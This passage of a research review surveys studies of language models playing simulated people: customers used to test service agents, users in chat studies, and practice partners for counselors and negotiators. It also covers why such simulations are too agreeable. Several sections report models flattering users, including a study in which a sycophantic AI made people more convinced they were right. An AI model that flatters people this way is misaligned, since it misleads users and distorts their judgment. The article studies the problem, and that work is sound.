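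Seshadri and colleagues tried a simpler instruction, telling GPT-4o to use polite expressions only once or twice per conversation. The simulation then matched some groups better, including Indian and Kenyan participants, and others worse, including white speakers of Standard American English.

### Which people?

Those groups come from the main part of Seshadri and colleagues' study, which tested whether one simulated customer can stand in for different kinds of people. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and had each complete four of 18 retail tasks. GPT-4o was the agent throughout and also played the simulated customer.

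The agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% of the time with Americans. Among the Americans, it succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference was 19 percentage points, though that group included only 22 AAVE speakers.

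The simulation was about right on average for one group and 11 points too optimistic for the other. A company that saw only the simulated 50% couldn't tell that its agent served some customers worse. The study can't show that dialect caused the gap, because the two groups also differed by race and possibly in other ways the researchers didn't measure.

Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18 to 34, success ranged from 43.5% in Kenya to 46.2% in India, with no significant differences across countries. Giving the simulator a typical local first name and a home city reduced the calibration error by 7.9 points for India, increased it by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed it for Nigeria.

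Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulations underestimate success on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of Americans. But the researchers used the same five runs to decide which tasks were hard. A task with a true success rate of 20% will produce five failures about a third of the time, and will then look easier in new runs with anybody, including the same simulator. This probably doesn't explain the whole 30.8%, but it makes the simulation's error look larger than it is. Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by basing difficulty on the average across all their simulators.

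An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Two companies with equally good agents could therefore report scores about nine points apart if they used different simulators.

### The people were acting too

Participants in both studies played customers whose wishes they learned from a written description, which they could misread. A real customer returning an air purifier knows what they bought and cares about the refund. Seshadri and colleagues found that participants playing customers caused most of the failures in the human conversations, so misreadings may explain some of the gap between people and simulators. Real customers might then do better than 63.6%. But they might also get angrier than someone paid to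 finish the conversation, or give up, as many parents did in the matchmaking study.

Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which participants had played their part badly. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If it tended to reject terse or uncooperative participants, the remaining sample would be more cooperative than the full group recruited.

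The results may not hold for other people or other agents. All the participants lived in the United States, and 89% reported English as their primary language. They spoke to only one agent, and a different one might have annoyed them more or less. The word searches also don't show whether an angry message followed a mistake by the agent, so the score for reactions to errors measures how often certain expressions appear anywhere in the conversation.

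### Models flatter simulated users more

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems because it has no scripted tasks. The researchers had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four versions of Meta's Llama model about subjects they chose within broad themes, such as their values or emotional wellbeing. They then gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics and what the participant had written about their values and how an AI should behave, and had it hold the same kinds of conversations.

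Another model graded the user's sycophancy in every conversation from 1 to 10. The simulated users averaged 3.41 and the real ones 1.18, and 90% of the real users scored 1. The simulated users praised the assistant, agreed with it and asked for its opinions.

The Llama models were also more opinionated with simulated users than with people, and their sycophancy was 0.41 points higher. Some of the Llama versions had been through extra training on human preferences, which raised their sycophancy by 0.50 points, so replacing people with simulated users had almost as large an effect as the training. A developer who tested an old model on people and a new one on simulated users could easily mistake the effect of the users for a change in the model.

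When a person became more sycophantic, the model's next reply tended to be more sycophantic too, but when a simulated user did, the reply tended to be less so. Escalating flattery therefore cannot explain the higher average sycophancy in the simulated conversations. The choice of subjects may be part of the cause, since simulated users often discussed remote work or universal basic income, while only people brought up abortion or immigration to Britain.

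GPT-4o reproduced the participants' overall ranking of the four models. A random ranking would match exactly one time in 24, so this is encouraging, though four models are very few. GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individual preferences, picking a participant's favorite model 32% of the time when guessing would be right 25% of the time. The order in which it read the conversations strongly affected its choices. It preferred the model it read first in 45% of cases and the one it read last in only 7%, so anyone using such rankings needs to shuffle the order.

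### Choosing and training agents with simulated customers

Inflated success rates can distort the choice between two agents only if one agent's rate is inflated more than the other's. Suppose one agent acts immediately on whatever the customer says, while the other first checks for missing details. With simulated customers who supply everything, the hasty agent might succeed 80% of the time and the careful one 78%. With people who leave things out, the figures might be 60% and 68%. These figures are invented. Zhou and colleagues tested only one agent with people, so their results don't show how often such reversals happen.

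The risk is greater in training, where a developer has an agent practice on simulated users and rewards it for good conversations. The agent then learns whatever works on those users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this with a small general-purpose chat assistant. They trained one copy with a model they had only told to play a user, and another with a simulator fine-tuned on real people's messages to chatbots. The training was otherwise the same.

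The first copy's score from AI judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with the simulator it had trained with. But when 283 people compared the assistants in pairs while working on blog posts, stories and personal statements, they preferred this copy to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the copy trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time. Using a larger model to play the user didn't significantly help the first approach.

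A developer can catch some of this without recruiting anyone by testing the assistant on a simulator it hasn't trained with. Suh and colleagues' two copies were practically tied when paired with the role-playing simulator, but with the fine-tuned simulator the first scored 72.9 and the second 82.5.

Training with more varied simulated customers may also produce better customer-service agents. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) compared two agents in 239 live chats with people. The agent trained only on ordinary simulated customers succeeded in 29.5% of its chats. The other, which had also trained on conversations with more varied and difficult simulated customers, succeeded in 36.4%. With about 120 chats per agent, this difference could be chance. The second agent also had a lower rate of unwanted actions, 10.2% compared with 18.6%. That is somewhat stronger evidence, and perhaps more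 important to a company whose agent can cancel orders.

Training an agent with simulated customers who are harder to understand isn't enough by itself to make it better at serving them. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, deleted about 40% of the sentences in simulated customers' replies before the agent could read them. This lowered the success rate of an agent trained on complete replies from 53.9% to 41.2% on retail tasks. An agent trained on incomplete replies did no better when tested with them, at 39.2%, and did worse than the first agent with complete replies.

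In a second set of tasks, about booking hotels, trains and restaurants, the researchers warned the agent that replies might be incomplete. The agent then asked for information five times as often after a gap, but its success rate hardly changed. Success improved more with a training method that had the agent write down what it still needed to know and rewarded it for individual steps instead of only for the final result. This method raised a small model's success rate with incomplete replies on these tasks from 72.0% to 76.8%. The customers were still simulated, and randomly deleting a sentence only crudely imitates a person who doesn't think to mention something.

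## People who rehearse with simulated partners

People also practice on simulated partners. A student counselor can talk to a simulated patient before meeting a real one, and an employee can ask a simulated boss for a raise. Like AI agents trained on simulated customers, learners may pick up whatever works on the simulated partner, whether or not it works on people. They also form an opinion of their own ability, which affects whether they feel ready for the real conversation.

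### The CARE trial

In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial of CARE, a website where novices counsel simulated patients by text. The 94 participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and had less than a year of counseling experience. Most had studied psychology, social work or a related field.

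After a five-minute tutorial, each participant had three chats. The first was a ten-minute chat with a man who felt lonely after a holiday. The second was a 20-minute practice session with a veteran trying to reconnect with his children. The third was a ten-minute chat with a young adult who had low self-esteem. GPT-4o played all three patients, using prompts that experienced counselors had helped design.

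The researchers randomly assigned participants to practice with or without AI feedback. The feedback came from a separate model, fine-tuned on expert comments about counseling conversations. For each message a participant sent, this model identified strengths and weaknesses and suggested a better reply.

To measure skill, Louie and colleagues trained classifiers to label the participants' messages. They compared the first and last chats on the share of messages that showed strong empathy, asked good questions or reflected well, meaning that the counselor said back what the patient had expressed. They also counted messages with inappropriate suggestions. The figures in brackets are effect sizes in standard deviations:

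| Share of messages with | Change after practice alone (points) | Change after practice with feedback (points) | Difference between groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 (−0.52) | +5.4 (0.23) | 15 (0.72) |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 (0.18) | +3.7 (0.32) | 2.3 (0.20) |
| Strong questions | +2.4 (0.12) | +6.6 (0.36) | 4.1 (0.22) |
| Inappropriate suggestions | −5.9 (−0.39) | −5.5 (−0.28) | 0.4 (0.02) |

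The difference in empathy is the clearest result. The gains in reflections (p = 0.034) and questions (p = 0.018) after feedback would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for the trial's 21 planned comparisons.

Counselors who practiced for 20 minutes without feedback showed less empathy afterward, but the practice may not be the cause. Everyone met the patients in the same order, and the last patient was less open about her feelings than the first, so she may have given counselors fewer openings for an empathetic reply. This doesn't explain the 15-point difference between the groups, since both met the same patients. The trial is therefore good evidence that feedback helps, but much weaker evidence that practice alone does harm. It also had no group that skipped the practice session, so it can't show whether practice alone is better than no practice.

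### Why empathy fell and bad advice did too

Louie and colleagues suggest that participants learned from how the patients reacted. The patients, prompted to resist suggestions, deflected participants who kept offering solutions, so participants offered fewer. But the patients didn't respond any differently to empathetic messages. A counselor who acknowledged the veteran's grief got much the same reply as one who ignored it, so without feedback, nothing in the conversation encouraged more empathy.

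One published instruction may have made this worse by telling the simulated patient to respond to encouragement with hesitation and to doubt its significance. That may well be realistic for someone who is depressed, but it gives a beginner little reason to keep offering encouragement.

The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results and didn't test it separately. Some of their other data support it. Participants whose feedback contained more examples of strong empathy showed more empathy in the last chat, though the researchers hadn't randomized how many examples each person saw.

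Other data suggest that people who practiced without feedback may have learned that the patients were stubborn, but not that a counselor should first help a patient explore the problem. After the last chat, 48% of them named suggestions among the things they had done well, compared with 14% of those who had received feedback. Some of those without feedback had kept rephrasing the same solution to persuade the patient.

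The scoring may also favor the feedback group. The model that gave the feedback and the classifiers that graded the chats were trained mainly on the same set of expert comments, so the feedback group was coached to meet the standard used to grade it. Several participants complained about being told over and over to repeat the patient's feelings. If the experts overvalued this, the classifiers would count it as improvement whether or not a real patient found it helpful.

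### A kind partner and an unresponsive one

The CARE patients were hard to help rather than too kind, and at least 88 of the 94 participants rated each of them as authentic. If the researchers' explanation is right, the patients' flaw was that they reacted the same way to good and bad moves, which affects a learner differently than excessive kindness would.

Suppose an employee is practicing how to ask for a raise and alternates between two approaches, a well-prepared argument and a threat to quit. The real boss would agree 60% of the time after the argument and 20% of the time after the threat. If one approach works better in practice, the employee switches to it for good, and otherwise keeps alternating. The employee expects to do as well with the boss as at the end of practice. These invented figures show what happens with four practice partners:

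| Practice partner | Agrees after the argument | Agrees after the threat | Success the employee expects | Success with the real boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just like the boss | 60% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Kind but responsive | 90% | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| Kind and unresponsive | 90% | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Harsh and unresponsive | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The employee learns the right approach from the kind but responsive partner, because the argument still succeeds 40 points more often than the threat. But the employee then expects to succeed with the boss 90% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. The employee can't learn which approach is better from the two unresponsive partners, and making the partner harsher only changes the employee's mood. The CARE patients may have been like the last partner in how they responded to empathy.

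If a simulated partner's kindness adds the same amount to every reaction, it cancels out when the learner compares two moves, as the constant $a$ does in the message experiments. An unresponsive partner has a multiplier $b$ of zero, so it reacts the same way to both moves and the learner can't use its reactions to tell them apart.

In practice, an extremely kind partner can be unresponsive because it can't agree more than 100% of the time. If it agrees after 95% of arguments and 85% of threats, the difference is only 10 percentage points. With the real boss, about 22 tries of each approach would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference. With the kind partner, it would take about 140 tries of each, which is more than almost anyone rehearses a request for a raise.

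*Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of simulating an opponent in a conflict. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 started offering solutions early, even if the user had made no attempt to resolve the dispute. In another version, the model first scored how close the conflict was to resolution, but the character stayed angry whatever the user did. A learner couldn't have found out from either version which approach calms people down. The full version also identified the type of move at each turn, and the character gave ground only after the user had made several cooperative moves.

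The ordinary prompt's fault was easy to miss early in a conversation. People ranked four versions, and the researchers summarized the rankings with a score that is 1 for a version always ranked first and 0.25 for one always ranked last. In the first three turns, the ordinary prompt scored 0.60 and the full version 0.58. Over the last three messages, the ordinary prompt scored 0.29 and the full version 0.82. A developer who tested a practice partner for only a minute or two could therefore easily choose the wrong version.

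### A test with a real person

Shaikh and colleagues then tested whether practicing with the full version helped people in a conflict with a real person. They recruited 40 adults online and gave all of them a four-minute video and a written summary on resolving conflicts. Half could also practice on three simulated conflicts. During practice, the system commented on each message and showed how the other person might have reacted to a different one.

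Afterward, each participant had a 20-message text chat with one of the researchers, who played the other side in a new conflict and did not know how the participant had trained. The participants knew they were talking to a real person and got no help.

| Average number of times per chat | Video and summary only | With simulated practice |
|---|---|---|
| Addressing what each side wants or needs | 1.5 | 3.0 |
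| Proposing a solution | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Threatening or coercing | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Appealing to rules or rights | 0.5 | about 0 |

This is an impressive result for less than half an hour of training. The evidence is stronger for the increases in the two cooperative moves, which had p-values below 0.001. The declines in the two hostile moves had p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, which is not very strong evidence when the researchers tested eight kinds of moves.

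Practice seems to have helped participants use the strategies, but the practice group did not do significantly better on a quiz about the strategies' names. One participant who had only the video and summary said the strategies were easy to read about and much harder to use.

The researcher in the final chat followed a set of rules: start out hostile, retaliate against threats and give way after repeated cooperation. The simulated opponents had behaved in much the same way, so the study shows that the skill carried over to a person who reacts as the theory says people do. A real colleague might stay angry after several reasonable proposals, or give in to the first threat. The researchers also counted the participants' moves, which is easier than judging whether a conflict has been resolved.

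The practice group had a responsive opponent, comments on their messages and examples of better ones, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the three. The group may also have spent longer training, since participants could stop at any point within the 25-minute limit.

### How much comes from the feedback

The largest study in this area separated practice from feedback. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 American adults comfort characters played by GPT-4o, who had troubles such as a lost job or a parent's death. Each participant had three four-minute text chats, each with a different character. Between chats, one group got no feedback, a second watched two videos by a communication expert, a third got comments from an AI coach, and a fourth got both the videos and the comments.

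GPT-4o scored every chat on three helpful behaviors, such as validating the person's emotions, and three unhelpful ones, such as giving unsolicited advice. The researchers counted an improvement as reliable only if it was larger than their estimate of how much a participant's score would vary by chance.

| Between chats | Overall effect (standard deviations) | Reliably improved | Reliably got worse |
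|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | – | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Two short videos | 0.55 | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% | 0.4% |
| Videos and AI coach | 1.26 | 26.3% | 0.4% |

Chance alone should make about 2.5% of people look reliably better, so the 2.9% in the first row is close to no improvement. These participants had only two more chats after the first, and longer practice might have helped them more. Still, as in the CARE trial, practice did little unless people also got guidance from outside the conversation on what to change.

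The videos lasted 92 seconds in total and still had more than half the effect of the coach. They reduced unsolicited advice by about as much as the coach did (0.56 and 0.57 standard deviations). Someone whose main fault is giving too much advice may not need a simulated partner to correct it.

As in the CARE trial, the coach and the scoring followed the same principles, and in this study both also used the same model. But Kumar and colleagues had 150 other people read pairs of chats and choose the one that would make a person feel more heard. The ranking based on their choices correlated at 0.75 with GPT-4o's scores, so the scores reflect something people value.

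The size of the benefit is less certain. The researchers say an independent reader would prefer the post-coaching chat about two thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to the readers' choices gives about 58% for an improvement of that size, which is noticeable but modest. The readers also judged transcripts, and nobody in the study comforted a real person.

Participants still sounded different from one another after using the AI coach. They used one of its recommended phrases in full in only about 1% of later chats. Four language models given the same task gave replies that were far more alike than the participants'.

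### Learners who wanted a harder partner

In each of the next three projects, some users found their practice partners too easy. For *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) built Trucey, a chatbot that gives advice on asking for a raise, a promotion or time off and then plays the user's boss. The user first describes the boss's personality so that Trucey can imitate it. The researchers deliberately made the simulated boss mean and resistant. Even so, five of the 15 people they interviewed liked the idea of rehearsing but wanted tougher scenarios and "stricter pushbacks."

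Six others rejected rehearsing with an AI altogether, mainly because they thought it couldn't reproduce how unpredictable a real negotiation is. One said that a person might panic or freeze during the real conversation, which no AI could predict. A stricter simulated boss probably wouldn't satisfy these people.

Interviewers have a similar problem with simulated participants who talk too readily. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 21 researchers try out their interview questions on simulated participants. Nine said the simulations made interviewing too easy or lacked the difficulties of real interviews. The project used GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so the problem isn't confined to older models.

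One of the 21 found that the simulated participants' answers covered everything she wanted to hear, so she had little desire to ask follow-up questions. In her experience, real people reveal things bit by bit. Another interviews people who are deaf or hard of hearing. The simulated participants answered in fluent English, so she got no practice in rephrasing questions that someone hadn't understood.

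Simulated participants can be unresponsive as well as kind. If they give full, thoughtful answers to both a vague question and a precise one, the interviewer can't tell which needs rewriting. Adding a quirk doesn't necessarily help. One simulated participant that was supposed to be hesitant began every answer with "um," however easy the question.

The rehearsals were still useful for finding gaps in a study's design. One researcher studying why people use AI for some tasks and not others had planned to interview only AI users. After the system suggested a group of people who avoid AI, she decided to include people with negative views of it. Such a suggestion can be useful even if the simulated people are nothing like real ones.

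In *Building Scaffolding Dialogue Data with LLM-Simulated Novices*, Chen, Molnar and colleagues (2025) reversed the roles by having 18 people who coach university teachers advise simulated instructors in 123 conversations. The prompt described turning down one to four suggestions as normal, but the coaches reported that the simulated instructors kept agreeing. In one published conversation, a simulated biology teacher welcomes a student survey, a choice of assignments and group work in turn, usually with thanks. The coaches found these conversations easier and less authentic than working with real teachers.

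The study collected conversations to train an AI coach, so it didn't measure whether the experts' own coaching got better or worse. It does show how quality ratings can miss the problem, because none of its criteria directly measured whether the learner ever said no. On a three-point scale covering things like relevance and depth, the simulated conversations averaged 2.80, and four recorded sessions with real teachers scored 3.

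### Does easy practice make people overconfident?

The example of the kind boss depends on people judging their ability by how well practice goes. The CARE trial provides some evidence that they do. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 7 after the first and last chats. Among those who practiced without feedback, confidence in listening, questioning and reflecting feelings rose by 0.36 points, although their skills in these areas hadn't clearly improved and their empathy had fallen. Among those who received feedback, confidence rose by only 0.13 points, which could be due to chance.

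Louie and colleagues also ranked participants by confidence and by performance. Before practice, the group without feedback ranked 11.6 percentile points lower on confidence than on performance in these skills. Afterward, it ranked 5.7 points higher on confidence. The feedback group showed no significant change, but the difference between the two groups' changes wasn't significant either (p = 0.19), so the trial doesn't establish that feedback prevents overconfidence. Because the patients were resistant, the trial also can't show that kind patients cause overconfidence. Practice alone may make people feel more capable.

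A small pilot is consistent with this but adds little evidence. In *FaciliTrain*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 12 people practice leading a simulated group discussion by voice, half of them with AI feedback. People's comfort with leading a discussion fell by 0.67 points with feedback and rose by 0.33 without it. But the feedback group had started much higher, at 4.33 versus 3.00, and was still more comfortable at the end. Both groups did equally well in a final discussion with simulated people, though with only six people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

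People are poor judges of their own performance. In Kumar and colleagues' study, 87% of participants said they had shown "quite a bit" or "very much" that they understood the other person, while GPT-4o rated 9% that highly. Participants who rated themselves highly on this did no better than the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that the improvements researchers thought they had made to their interview plans only partly matched their actual changes.

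Meeting a real opponent may correct some of this. In Shaikh and colleagues' study, both groups described themselves as less cooperative and more forceful after the chat with the researcher than at the start. The people who had practiced rated themselves as more forceful than the others, even though they had made about a third as many threats.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a live experiment in which people discussed a conflict with an AI that either flattered them or didn't. Flattery made people 1.06 points more convinced on the rating scale that they were in the right, and 0.51 points less willing to repair the relationship. People also rated the flattering AI's answers higher and were more likely to say they would use it again.

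This experiment shows that an agreeable AI can change how people see their own conduct after a single conversation, but it is only indirect evidence about rehearsal. The AI gave advice instead of playing the other person in the conflict, and it told people they were right rather than giving in to them. Believing that you were right in an argument is also different from believing that you argue well. The experiment didn't test participants in a real conversation afterward, so it can't show whether their confidence exceeded their ability.

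The preference for the flattering AI may matter more for training. The people who complained that Trucey was too agreeable wanted a harder partner, but others might enjoy winning and choose whichever practice app lets them win most often. Developers competing for users would then have a reason to keep their simulated people easy, even if they know how to make them tougher.

### What the final tests measured

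Only one of the training studies tested people's skills in a live conversation with another person:

| Study | Final test |
|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues | Text chat with a researcher playing a role |
| Louie and colleagues | Text chat with a simulated patient |
| Kumar and colleagues | Text chats with simulated people, with human readers checking the scores |
| Jiang and colleagues | Discussion with three simulated people |
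| Duddu and colleagues | Questionnaire about fear, confidence and readiness |

None of these studies observed people in a later conversation with a real client, boss or grieving friend, and none randomly varied how kind the practice partner was. Shaikh and colleagues compared agreeable, stubborn and responsive opponents, but only on how convincing they were, and all their trainees practiced with the responsive one.

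A fairly simple experiment could test whether kind simulated partners harm learners. Researchers would randomly assign learners to practice with one of four partners, which would be kind or tough overall, and responsive to good moves or not. After practice, learners would say how well they expected to do, then talk to a person who didn't know which partner they had practiced with. If the numerical example is right, responsiveness would mainly affect performance, and kindness would mainly affect the gap between expectation and performance. Until someone runs this experiment, the claim of harm rests on a plausible argument and complaints from users.

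### A handbook, a friend or an actor

Whether a flawed simulated partner is worth using depends on what the learner would do otherwise. Many would read advice instead. Duddu and colleagues randomly assigned 267 people to use Trucey, ordinary ChatGPT or a handbook containing the same negotiation advice as Trucey.

The handbook raised people's sense of empowerment at work by 0.26 points, compared with 0.04 for each chatbot, and people found it easier to use than Trucey. Fear of negotiating fell by 0.19 points with Trucey and 0.10 with the handbook, and rose by 0.14 with ChatGPT. The difference between Trucey and the handbook could easily be chance. All three made people more willing to start a negotiation. In the interviews, people liked being able to skim the handbook and see everything at once.

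However, people can feel prepared and still negotiate badly. In Shaikh and colleagues' study, people who had only the video and summary behaved much worse in the live conflict than those who had also practiced. A handbook might therefore get better questionnaire ratings than practice but leave people less able to negotiate with their boss. This is a guess, since the two studies taught different skills, but it is a good reason not to choose a training method by how confident it makes people feel.

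None of these studies included practice with a friend, the obvious free alternative. Friends may also be too kind. Duddu and colleagues argue that human practice partners often avoid being harsh to protect the relationship, while an AI can play a hostile boss without social consequences. But a friend who knows the learner can say afterward which argument sounded weak, and the CARE trial suggests that such comments matter more than the role-play itself. A friend could also comment on the transcript of a simulated rehearsal, without having to play the boss.

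The established method in medical training is to practice with paid actors, called standardized patients. Louie and colleagues cite meta-analyses finding that practice with them improves communication skills and confidence. Trainers can tell an actor to open up only when the trainee shows empathy, and the actor can notice a pause or a nervous tone of voice that a text chat leaves out. But actors need training and scheduling, so most novices get few sessions with them.

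Louie and colleagues compare CARE's effects on reflections and questions (0.32 and 0.36 standard deviations) with effects of 0.29 to 0.49 in a study of human supervision during role-plays. CARE's figures are changes between chats with two different patients, so their similarity to the supervision study's figures doesn't establish that CARE works as well as human training. Compared with practice alone, feedback improved the two skills by only 0.20 and 0.22 standard deviations, and either difference could be due to chance. A fair comparison would randomly assign trainees to simulated patients or actors and test both groups on people.

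For now, a training program with a small budget for actors might do best to let trainees practice on simulated patients with feedback, and save the actors for a final session. Trainees would then see how they do with a person who can't be won over or worn down by the habits that work on a language model, and the program could check whether the simulated practice had helped.

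## Why simulated people are often too kind, and what has been tried

Practice partners can give in too soon, but they can also resist whatever the learner does. Simulated people in the other uses go wrong in different ways too:

| Who the model plays | Usual error | Direction | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters in a poll | Too little variety, stereotyped groups | Depends on the question | A false picture of public opinion, especially of people who don't fit their group |
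| Readers of a message | Effects about twice the real size | Exaggerated | Money spent on a weak message, or an experiment with too few participants |
| One particular person | Too much like everyone else, with textbook answers | Often too positive | Offers aimed at the wrong individuals |
| Shoppers | Cautious ratings, but too much interest in conversation | Too low or too high | A good product dropped, or a bad sales pitch kept |
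| Peer reviewers | Generous scores, especially for weak papers | Usually too kind, sometimes too harsh with a strict prompt | A paper submitted too early |
| Customers testing an AI agent | Politeness, and details nobody asked for | Usually too kind | An agent that fails with real customers |
| Practice partners | Giving in too soon, or never | Either | Overconfidence, or the wrong lesson |

Kindness is most common when the model talks to someone or grades someone's work. It explains little about errors in simulated polls, because being kind doesn't favor one party over another, and Verasight's simulations leaned different ways in different tests. Stereotypes and a lack of variety are more plausible causes of those errors.

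Models don't reliably favor "yes" when answering survey questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes a test by Braun with 37,975 survey-style questions about legal texts. The models leaned toward "no" in English, whereas people tend to lean toward "yes". In the benchmark's own results, some models strongly favored "yes" and others "no".

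### Does preference training make models too kind?

The usual explanation is preference training. People like agreement, so a model rewarded for pleasing them learns to agree, and may still agree when it plays a customer or a reviewer. The best-known evidence is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, which found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. But a model could also pick up a positivity bias from ordinary text before any preference training. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) cites research that found such a bias in human language.

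Newer preference data fit Sharma's explanation. In Kirk and colleagues' study, more sycophantic replies had slightly better odds of being a participant's favorite (odds ratio 1.18). *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that in two widely used preference datasets, the preferred replies were more positive in tone than the rejected ones.

The training data reward pleasantness, but showing that training on them makes simulated people too pleasant requires comparing the same model before and after training. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made the largest such comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They collected psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses, gave models the transcripts and measured the probability each model assigned to what the person actually did.

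Base models, which have only learned to predict text, nearly always did better than the same models after further training. Performance dropped by an average of 0.11 standard deviations in models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 in models trained to reason. These drops are small, but for instruction-following models the drop grew from 0.02 in Alibaba's Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

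Too little variety in the later versions' answers can't fully explain their lower scores. If that were the only problem, they would lose points for overconfidence but still pick the most common response as often as the earlier versions did. Binz and colleagues found that they picked it less often.

The experiments include tasks such as telling real words from invented ones, where kindness is irrelevant. The study therefore shows that turning a model into an assistant makes it less like people in general, but not whether it makes the model kinder. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) calls such models normative, meaning that they tend to describe what people should do rather than what they do.

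*SimBench* (2025) found that base models were more accurate on questions that divided people, while instruction-tuned models were more accurate where most people agreed. This difference matters more for polls. It fits the narrow spread of many simulated survey answers, and it could occur even if the model weren't kind.

Preference training is also only one stage in making an assistant. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares versions of three open models saved after each stage to find where sycophancy originates. For two of them, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, most scores changed more in the first stage, when the model learns to imitate example answers, than in preference training. This is a good reason not to blame preference training alone, although the result may not carry over to a model playing a customer, because the questions were about language research, philosophy and politics.

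Using a base model avoids all these stages, but base models are harder to survey. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), they tended to list several answer options instead of choosing one, while at most 0.8% of human participants' responses were invalid. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) suggests that the choice between base models and assistants depends on the task, because they have different strengths in emulating individual respondents and estimating how a whole group would answer.

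### An assistant in a customer's role

A model trained to be a helpful assistant may keep acting like one when told to play a customer. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, tested this with a conversation in which the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. Someone who needed the answer could hardly supply it, but GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to 61% of the time.

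In another test, the assistant said it was unsure and suggested a different topic. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, kept to its original question only 71% of the time, while a real customer who wants a refund is usually harder to distract.

In the same study, Naous and colleagues ran the experiment that best isolates the effect of assistant training. They trained simulators on identical conversations, starting either from a base model or from the assistant made from it. The simulators that started as base models better predicted what real users wrote. Among those that started as assistants, the 8-billion-parameter simulator did worse than the 1-billion-parameter one. The experiment measured how well the simulators matched people's wording, so it is only indirect evidence about patience or generosity.

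Prompts can add to the problem by giving the simulator every fact at once. If one paragraph contains the booking number, the reason for the trip and the refund the customer would accept, the easiest reply is to repeat it all. In early trials, Naous and colleagues found that a simulator given a complete description of the user's wishes mostly repeated it.

But a model given the facts doesn't have to reveal them. In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) gave simulators a list of everything a person might confide to a chatbot. Without special training, models disclosed nearly as much to an upsetting chatbot as to a considerate one. A simulator trained to hold back did so even though its prompt contained the same kind of list.

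People's own social desirability bias may also contribute, because models can learn it from what people write. But human survey answers contain the same bias, so it can explain why simulated answers look even better than human ones only if people present themselves more favorably in public writing than in anonymous surveys.

Nobody has tested all these explanations on one task. A researcher could take a single model at each stage of its training, have it play the same customers with full or partial facts, and compare the results with real conversations. So far, there is stronger evidence that assistant training as a whole makes simulated people too kind than that any one stage does.

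### Rewording the question

In surveys, researchers reduce social desirability bias by promising anonymity or by asking what "other people" think. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) tried similar wording on three models. Each model answered ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies for 5,441 simulated respondents.

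Nine of the questions had an answer that the researchers classed as socially desirable, such as more government help with health insurance. They measured the bias by comparing how far simulated and human answers leaned toward the desirable option. For example, if 70% of simulated respondents and 50% of people chose it, the gap would be +0.20. All three models had a positive average gap. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly measures the overall shift and how many individual questions shift in the benevolent direction.

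The next table ignores the direction of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel out. A negative change means the simulated answers moved closer to the human ones.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap with the original wording | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Change when asking what "this respondent" thinks | −0.064 | +0.029 | −0.043 |
| Change with third-person and more neutral wording | −0.065 | +0.043 | −0.050 |
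| Change when telling the model to value logic | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042 |
| Change when asking for sincerity and promising no judgment | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065 |

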